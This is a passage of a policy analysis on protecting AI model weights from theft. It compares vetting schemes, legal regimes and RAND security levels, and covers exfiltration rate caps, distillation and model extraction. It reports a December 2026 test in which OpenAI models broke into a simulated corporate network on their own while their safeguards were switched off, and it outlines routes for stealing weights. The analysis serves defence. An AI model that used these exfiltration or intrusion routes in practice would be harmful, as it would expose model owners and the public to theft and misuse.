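If each of the 120 citizens costs an AI company $500,000 a year and can do nothing useful during the 243-day wait, the lost time would be worth roughly $40 million, more than 50 times the price of the investigations. The real loss would be smaller, since most people could do other work in the meantime. But this estimate leaves out the 80 people who could not apply.

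DCSA's price list does not cover secure buildings, whose cost varies too much with size, location and level of classification for a single figure to be useful. An approved room for a few analysts is a modest building project, but several hundred GPU servers would need an approved data centre with its own power, cooling and isolated network. A company that also wanted to sell the model to the public would need a second copy outside the classified network, and the clearances would do little to protect that copy.

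### Public trust investigations

The government already vets many people who never see classified information. It designates some jobs as positions of public trust because the holder could do serious damage, for example by misusing tax records or the controls of an important computer system. Investigators examine the person's conduct, criminal record and finances, and the agency decides whether they are suitable.

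Overbaugh testified that DCSA carried out 423,300 suitability investigations, nearly as many as the 426,400 for Secret clearances and about three times the 142,800 for Top Secret. It also ran about 1.6 million quick checks of criminal history and similar records.

Public trust vetting is not much cheaper than a clearance. At the Pentagon's rates, a moderate-risk investigation (Tier 2) costs $735, the same as one for a Secret clearance. A high-risk investigation (Tier 4) costs $4,810, about a quarter less than one for a Top Secret clearance. High-risk investigations for all 200 staff would cost $962,000, more than Top Secret investigations for the 120 citizens.

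The main advantage is that more people are eligible. Most federal jobs are reserved for citizens, but agencies accept some foreign nationals as contractors in public trust roles, often after several years of residence in the United States. In the example, the 30 green-card holders and some of the 50 visa holders could probably qualify. Recent arrivals would be harder to investigate because most of their records and former neighbours are abroad.

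### The nuclear industry's model

The closest precedent for vetting people at a private company comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. The NRC protects unclassified material called Safeguards Information, which includes reactors' detailed security plans, alarm layouts and arrangements for guards. The private companies that run the reactors write much of this material for their own sites, but Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC control it, with civil and criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure.

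To see Safeguards Information, a person must have a need to know it and be found trustworthy and reliable. The company usually makes that finding itself, after a background check that covers at least employment history, education, personal references and criminal history, which the FBI checks using fingerprints. Section 149 of the Act authorizes the fingerprinting. People can challenge errors in their records, and a company may not refuse access solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or dismissal. The rules do not require citizenship.

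Several features of this model would suit weights. It covers information that a company produces and keeps on its own premises, whereas the CUI program cannot cover weights C. It also lets an employer who knows the work decide who gets access, and all 200 people in the example could stay on the team if they passed.

However, the checks are weak against the people most likely to steal weights. A foreign intelligence service has little reason to recruit an engineer with a criminal record, and the FBI's files contain little about what a recent immigrant did abroad. A version for weights would also need to cover finances and foreign ties. DCSA sells agencies the components separately: $10 for a fingerprint check, $12 for a credit check, $74 for a screening of foreign risk and an $11 processing fee. That comes to $107 a person, or $21,400 for all 200.

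BIS already has a test of foreign ties that might work for deciding who may have access to weights. It lets some companies abroad share controlled technology with employees from third countries after screening them for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, business relationships or a residence there, and a salary from there. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone, but an employee with such contacts is presumed to be a diversion risk. A company protecting weights could apply the test to everyone, including American citizens. It would have to use some judgement, because the definition also covers continuing contact with nationals of those countries, which read literally includes an employee's phone calls to parents who are citizens of one.

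Only the NRC's personnel rules would be easy to copy. Its storage rules require computers that hold Safeguards Information to be cut off from any network that unauthorised people can reach. This works for a reactor's security plan, but a company could not serve a commercial model to the public from such computers.

Any lighter scheme also depends on someone enforcing the results of its checks. Auditors found that the Transportation Security Administration had failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports, and that some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). A company holding model weights could reduce this risk by linking its vetting system to the cluster's permissions, so that the cluster blocks read access until a check comes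 back clean and withdraws it automatically after a bad result.

### The legal authority for vetting

An agency can write vetting requirements for weights B into the contract, within the limits that the CUI program sets on extra controls. BIS can make vetting a condition of the licence for weights that need one to be exported, as it did in January 2025 for copies stored abroad. Neither method works for weights C while they stay in the United States and the company has no government contract.

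The owner of weights C can vet its own staff within the limits of employment and privacy law, and can accept the vetting help that NSPM-11 offers. But the FBI generally runs fingerprint checks for a private employer only when a federal or state statute authorises them. A compulsory scheme would need an act of Congress resembling sections 147 and 149. The act would have to name an agency to run the scheme, authorise the record checks, set penalties and give people who fail a way to appeal.

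Congress would also have to define which weights the scheme covered. The NRC has an easier task, because a reactor's alarm layout is easy to recognise and stays sensitive as long as the alarms are in place. The January 2025 rule showed how difficult it is to define a similar category for weights, and a statute with a fixed threshold would be slower to correct than a regulation.

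## Testing the protection against different attackers

Vetting reduces the risk from people authorized to handle the weights, but outsiders have many other ways to get them. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft listed 38 methods in nine categories. The researchers included a method if they found evidence that it had been used in a real attack, if several experts vouched for unpublished cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

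Attacks range from ordinary hacking to armed break-ins. An attacker can exploit a software flaw, use a stolen password, find a forgotten copy on a less secure server, tamper with a supplier's product or bribe an engineer. Some methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Experts helped score each attack method from 1 to 5 for each of RAND's five groups of attackers. A score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only widely available security. Attackers can try more than once, so the overall risk may be much higher. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65 percent.

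Eight attack methods are probably out of reach for criminals and industrial spies but feasible for leading state groups. A company that worries only about criminals can leave these methods out of its plans. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking. They disagreed more about eavesdropping, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers and the recruitment of insiders, although they generally considered insiders a serious risk. RAND thinks its scores may be too low, because most operations by the best-resourced states never become public.

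Strong protection against one route of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. RAND therefore calls for independent layers of security (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5) so that one failure does not expose the weights.

### Later work on the security levels

RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024, and several groups have since tried to work out how to reach it. Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, proposed a national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, partly because AI would make less-resourced attackers more capable. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and national security have worked on a technical roadmap and standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a version of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May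 2026.

Government standards bodies have also taken up the subject. For a July 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on an SL5 "overlay" for AI data centres, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST uses "overlay" to mean an adaptation of an existing catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system. The same month, NIST released Guo and Tomlinson's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The law firm Wiley's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as a response to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

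These standards are needed because ordinary ones fit AI poorly. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, warns that monitoring methods that work in an office may be infeasible at the volume of data an AI cluster moves. Operators may also hesitate to shut down a suspicious server because lost computing time is expensive. The analysis also says that data-centre standards outside classified settings rarely recommend enough protection against emanations, stray signals that an attacker can use to reconstruct what a machine is doing.

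None of these documents requires the owner of weights C, a company's own frontier model, to do anything. Voluntary practice was still well short of SL5 in May 2025. In a talk that month titled *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This was one person's informed guess, since the companies do not publish their levels.

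RAND's 2026 study extended the scale to the techniques used to develop a model and found 44 routes of attack on them. RAND treats suitable protection of the weights as a precondition for protecting the techniques, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques from them.

### Four sets of rules against five routes

RAND did not compare the legal regimes. The ratings in this table are inferences from the rules and RAND's benchmarks, not test results. They assume full compliance, which the audits and settlements described earlier give reason to doubt. The last column assumes a Top Secret network with no connection to the internet.

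| Route | CUI baseline (SP 800-171 Revision 2) | Enhanced CUI (SP 800-172, 2021 edition, if the agency selects it) | January 2025 conditions for storage abroad | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Partial: multifactor login for people, little detail on automated accounts | Good: two people must approve critical operations | Good: narrow interfaces and output caps limit what a stolen login can take | Strong: the thief also needs a way onto the network |
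| Software flaws | Partial: patches for known flaws | Good: isolation, and searches for intruders already inside | Good: fewer interfaces, with capped output | Good: remote attack is hard, but updates and portable drives can carry malicious code |
| Insiders | Weak: screening with no set content | Partial: one person cannot act alone | Partial: vetting plan and insider-threat program | Partial: clearances and continuous vetting |
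| Supply chain | Weak: no separate family of requirements | Partial: supplier risk plans and checks that software is genuine | Partial: supplier controls from SP 800-53 | Partial: approved products, but much of the same commercial hardware |
| Physical access | Partial: locks, escorts and visitor records | Partial: little beyond the baseline | Good: continuous guards and no windows in server areas | Strong: approved buildings and tight control of devices |

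The protections differ most in what an attacker can do with a stolen login. Under the CUI baseline, a thief who has an automated job's stored key may be able to read the whole weight file. The enhanced rules could require a second person to approve the export. On a classified network, the key would be useless to anyone who could not reach the network.

Patching does nothing against a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. RAND expects capable states to hold several at any time. The enhanced CUI rules are better suited to this problem because they were written on the assumption that some intruders will get in.

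Insiders are hard to guard against under every regime. RAND explains that a foreign recruiter can pose as anyone and choose a story that fits the employee's beliefs, so an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might believe that leaking a file will slow it down. A clearance investigation would find nothing wrong with that engineer's loyalties. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless a company cut access to the low tens of people, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights, but only through software that makes copying difficult.

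RAND lists the FedRAMP High standard under SL4, but meeting that standard alone is not enough to reach SL4, just as meeting SP 800-171 alone is not enough to reach SL3. SL4 also calls for confidential computing where available, hardware limits on output, and attempts by the company to steal its own weights. Of the three unclassified regimes, the January 2025 conditions probably came closest to SL4, because they combined FedRAMP High with output caps.

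Even a classified network can be breached. RAND's examples of breached organizations include American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear program. But isolating a network from the internet prevents the easiest remote attacks, and RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

### A cap on outgoing data

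The CUI baseline lacks a limit on how fast data can leave, a fairly simple safeguard for such a large file. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so dividing that by the connection's speed gives the shortest time in which a thief can copy the weights over it. The last column of the table assumes that the thief first compresses the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which usually reduces its quality somewhat.

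| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time after compression to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

The stricter federal standards don't set such a cap either. The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 calls for controlled transfers between networks but doesn't limit their rate. NIST's parent catalogue, SP 800-53, has a control for preventing the removal of data, and its guidance suggests looking for unusual volumes of traffic, but it sets no limit on the rate. The contractor with weights B, the model fine-tuned on CUI, would therefore have a cap only if it adopted one voluntarily or under its general duty of adequate security, or if the agency put one in the contract.

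For a one-terabyte model, the six-month limit in the January 2025 export conditions works out to about half a megabit per second, so even the slowest connection in the table would have been too fast for ordinary file access.

A cap has to apply to all connections together. If a company allowed 1 megabit per second on each of 100 connections, a thief who used them all could take the terabyte in about 22 hours.

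RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The answer may depend partly on how many customers the model has. Suppose each active user receives 300 bytes of text per second. If weights B serve 200 military users at once, the service needs 60 kilobytes per second, and a thief who used all of that bandwidth would need 193 days to move a terabyte. If weights C serve 100,000 people at once, the service needs 30 megabytes per second, and the thief could move a terabyte in just over nine hours.

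The owner of C could still cap every staff connection and let the public service send only text in the expected form. But an intruder who controlled the serving machines might disguise pieces of the weights as answers. This is one reason to enforce limits in separate hardware, which RAND recommends at SL4 and above.

A cap only slows the theft, so someone has to look for the thief in the meantime. Intruders spent about a year in the network of the American defence company described earlier, long enough to copy a terabyte even at 1 megabit per second. A cap also does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

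### The December 2026 hacking test

Defenders may have less time than they are used to. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated network of a fictional company with sensitive research. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

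The network was meant to be hard, without the weak route that the institute had deliberately left in its earlier simulations. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models tested hypotheses and built their own tools.

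Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, roughly what an intruder with a foothold but no login credentials would have. The network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or human users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

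Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute nevertheless calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test measured.

The institute did not assess Zero Energy against SP 800-171, so we can't conclude that a compliant contractor's network would be compromised in the same way. But experts had reviewed its design, which is more scrutiny than many contractors' networks get. A contractor that relies only on patches and access rules has good reason to worry about what an intruder could do after getting in.

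The result is much less informative about the enhanced CUI requirements. These assume that an intruder is already inside, much like the situation the setup error created, and rely heavily on a round-the-clock security team. The simulation had no such team, so it is unknown whether one would have caught the models.

The enhanced requirements call for an incident team that can deploy within 24 hours, which could be too slow. If an attack on a real cluster took the median 15.4 hours and the thief then had a gigabit connection, the terabyte of weights would be gone in under 18 hours. Capping the connection at 10 megabits per second would give the team more than nine extra days.

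An attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts needs only one to succeed, and the low estimate for one outside CMMC assessment, $104,670, would pay for about 620 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. A real attack would involve other expenses, and a customer would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards and account checks.

Other evidence suggests that strong defences still work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It averaged 52 percent on tasks that involved evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. The evasion result is relevant because Zero Energy had no defenders to evade.

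The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none of the weaknesses involved are new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. When models from four leading developers reached real systems during tests that summer, they mostly used basic means such as exposed credentials (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The CUI baseline addresses many of these weaknesses, so it is still worth implementing, but contractors have less time to correct a mistake before someone exploits it.

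RAND's 2024 scores are now less reliable, because RAND sorted attackers by skill and resources, and AI lets a small group buy skills that previously required a large staff. Safeguards that stopped most criminals in 2024 may stop fewer now, even if the safeguards are no weaker. RAND expected to correct its benchmarks over time, and the lower levels probably need correcting most, because they are meant for attackers with limited skills.

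### Criminal penalties and whom they reach

American law threatens weight thieves with long prison sentences. The main statutes are these:

| Law | Conduct | Maximum for an individual | Weights it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Wilfully exporting without a required licence | 20 years and $1 million per violation | Any that need a licence |
| Economic Espionage Act, section 1831 | Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government | 15 years and $5 million | B and C, if the company has kept them secret |
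| Economic Espionage Act, section 1832 | Stealing a trade secret for someone else's commercial benefit | 10 years and a fine | B and C, on the same condition |
| Espionage Act, section 793 | Unlawfully obtaining, keeping or disclosing national defence information | 10 years and a fine | Mainly A, the national laboratory's model, or B |
| Espionage Act, section 794 | Giving such information to a foreign government | Life, or death in certain cases | Mainly A or B |

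The CUI label does not add a general criminal penalty. An agency can discipline an employee who mishandles CUI, and the law behind a particular category may have its own penalties, as the nuclear laws do. The Espionage Act does not require a classification marking, but prosecutors must show that the information relates to national defence, and courts generally expect the government to have guarded it closely. That would be hard to establish for a commercial model that anyone can use through an app.

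These laws work best against people within reach of American police. An employee with a career, a home and a family in California has a lot to lose by breaking them. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The case concerned files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software, not model weights, but an engineer who copied weights would face the same statutes.

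An intelligence officer in another country usually has little to fear from an American court. In 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial in the United States. One exception is Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft-engine technology. Belgium extradited him after he travelled there, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, but the United States released him two years later in a prisoner exchange. Charges can restrict officers' travel and expose their methods, but a government that wants a frontier model will probably accept those consequences.

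Export law is even more one-sided, because it relies on licences and a thief will not apply for one. If a company exports without a licence, even by honest mistake, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also take away the company's right to export. But if a foreign intelligence service breaks in and copies the weights, the owner probably has not exported them, because it did not send them anywhere. The law therefore gives a company a strong reason to check its customers and foreign staff, and much less reason to secure its servers.

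### Whether a label leads to more security

An obvious objection to both CUI and export control is that labeling a file does not prevent its theft. A hacker who has reached the checkpoint directory will copy a file marked "CUI" as readily as an unmarked one, and the marking might even help the hacker identify which files are valuable.

Supporters of labelling can reply that it is meant to influence the owner. When a company's weights are stolen, some of the harm falls on people whom the thief later attacks with the model, so the company may spend less on security than the public would want. A legal duty, backed by audits and damages for false claims, gives it a reason to spend more. A label also forces the company to find out where the copies of its weights are, and RAND considers it critical to keep those copies on a limited number of monitored systems.

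Trade-secret law already works a little like this. Weights count as a trade secret only if the owner took "reasonable measures" to keep them secret, so a careless company may lose its claim against a thief. But whether the measures were reasonable depends on the circumstances, and a court decides that only after the theft.

The supporters' reply is correct in principle but depends on enforcement. Contractors mostly check their own compliance while the Pentagon's outside assessments are suspended, and settlements so far have punished false statements rather than weak security. The label also can't lead to spending on protections the rules omit, such as an output cap.

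The protection would probably change some companies' behaviour more than others'. A small contractor with poor security would have to improve a great deal to meet SP 800-171. A frontier laboratory that is moving from SL2 to SL3, as the 2025 estimate suggests, may already meet most of the baseline requirements for commercial reasons. The enhanced requirements would matter more for that laboratory. The owner of C is subject to neither the baseline nor the enhanced requirements.

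### How long secrecy is worth paying for

Secrecy protects a model's capabilities only until someone publishes an equally good model. Suppose an open-weight model matches weights C between three and six months after C's release.

If a comparable open-weight model appears within six months of a model's release, a thief who steals the weights on release day gains a lead of six months at most. Safeguards that slow the theft can shorten or eliminate that lead. For example, a transfer cap of 1 megabit per second stretches the theft of a terabyte to 93 days. If the open-weight model arrives after three months, the thief could by then download something roughly as good for free. If it takes six months, the thief would still gain about three months.

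Clearances look worse on this measure, because a contractor's employee waits about 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, longer than even the six-month gap. If a company decided on release day to restrict a model to cleared staff, a published model might match it before most of those staff could start work. The company would do better to start with measures it can apply within days, such as limiting output and removing unnecessary access.

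There are still several reasons to think frontier weights are worth protecting. The example counts from release day, so a thief who takes an unreleased model gains more time. A published model that looks as good overall as the stolen one may also be worse at particular skills. And a leading company keeps producing new models, so it always has some weights that are months ahead. It therefore needs good security permanently, even though each set of weights may need protection for less than a year.

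A delay of a few months can also be very valuable. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, defenders need time to use it and fix those flaws before attackers get the same ability. The case for secrecy is strongest when defenders are using the delay this way.

Training a rival model also gets cheaper over time. According to RAND's 2026 study, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a competitor could match a model that cost $100 million in computing to train for about $50 million eight months later and $25 million after 16 months, even if chip prices stayed the same.

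None of this applies in the same way to weights A or B if they contain sensitive information. Other developers may publish more capable models, but those will not include a reactor's security plan or a contractor's maintenance reports. How long such weights need protection depends on how long the information stays sensitive, which could be decades.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival may not need to steal the weights. RAND lists two methods that use only the model's ordinary interface. In one, model extraction, the attacker works out the actual weights from carefully chosen queries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They did not recover the rest of either model, and nobody has shown publicly that extraction can recover all of a frontier model's weights.

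Distillation, which means training another model on the original model's answers, is the more practical threat. The imitation may be much weaker on tasks that the collected answers do not cover. RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks like these was very uncertain.

An output cap is little help here because text is compact. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes, at roughly four bytes per token. Sending that much text at 1 megabit per second takes about nine hours, compared with 93 days for the weights. A company has to look for suspicious patterns of use instead. RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on the number of queries from the same credentials. A determined rival can spread its queries over many accounts, but this is slower and more expensive.

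The legal regimes offer little protection against distillation. SP 800-171 deals with access to systems that hold CUI, so a user with permission to query weights B could collect answers without breaking into anything. The January 2025 export rule also left API access open. A classified network gives much better protection because outsiders cannot query the model, but a company cannot sell a public service on one.

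The owner of C therefore has to decide how much to spend on guarding the weights when every paying customer can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. But distillation takes time, costs money and leaves records with the company, which can close accounts and change the service. A thief with the weights has the complete model at once and can remove its safeguards without anyone watching. The agency can reduce both risks for weights B by keeping the model on its own network and limiting who may query it.
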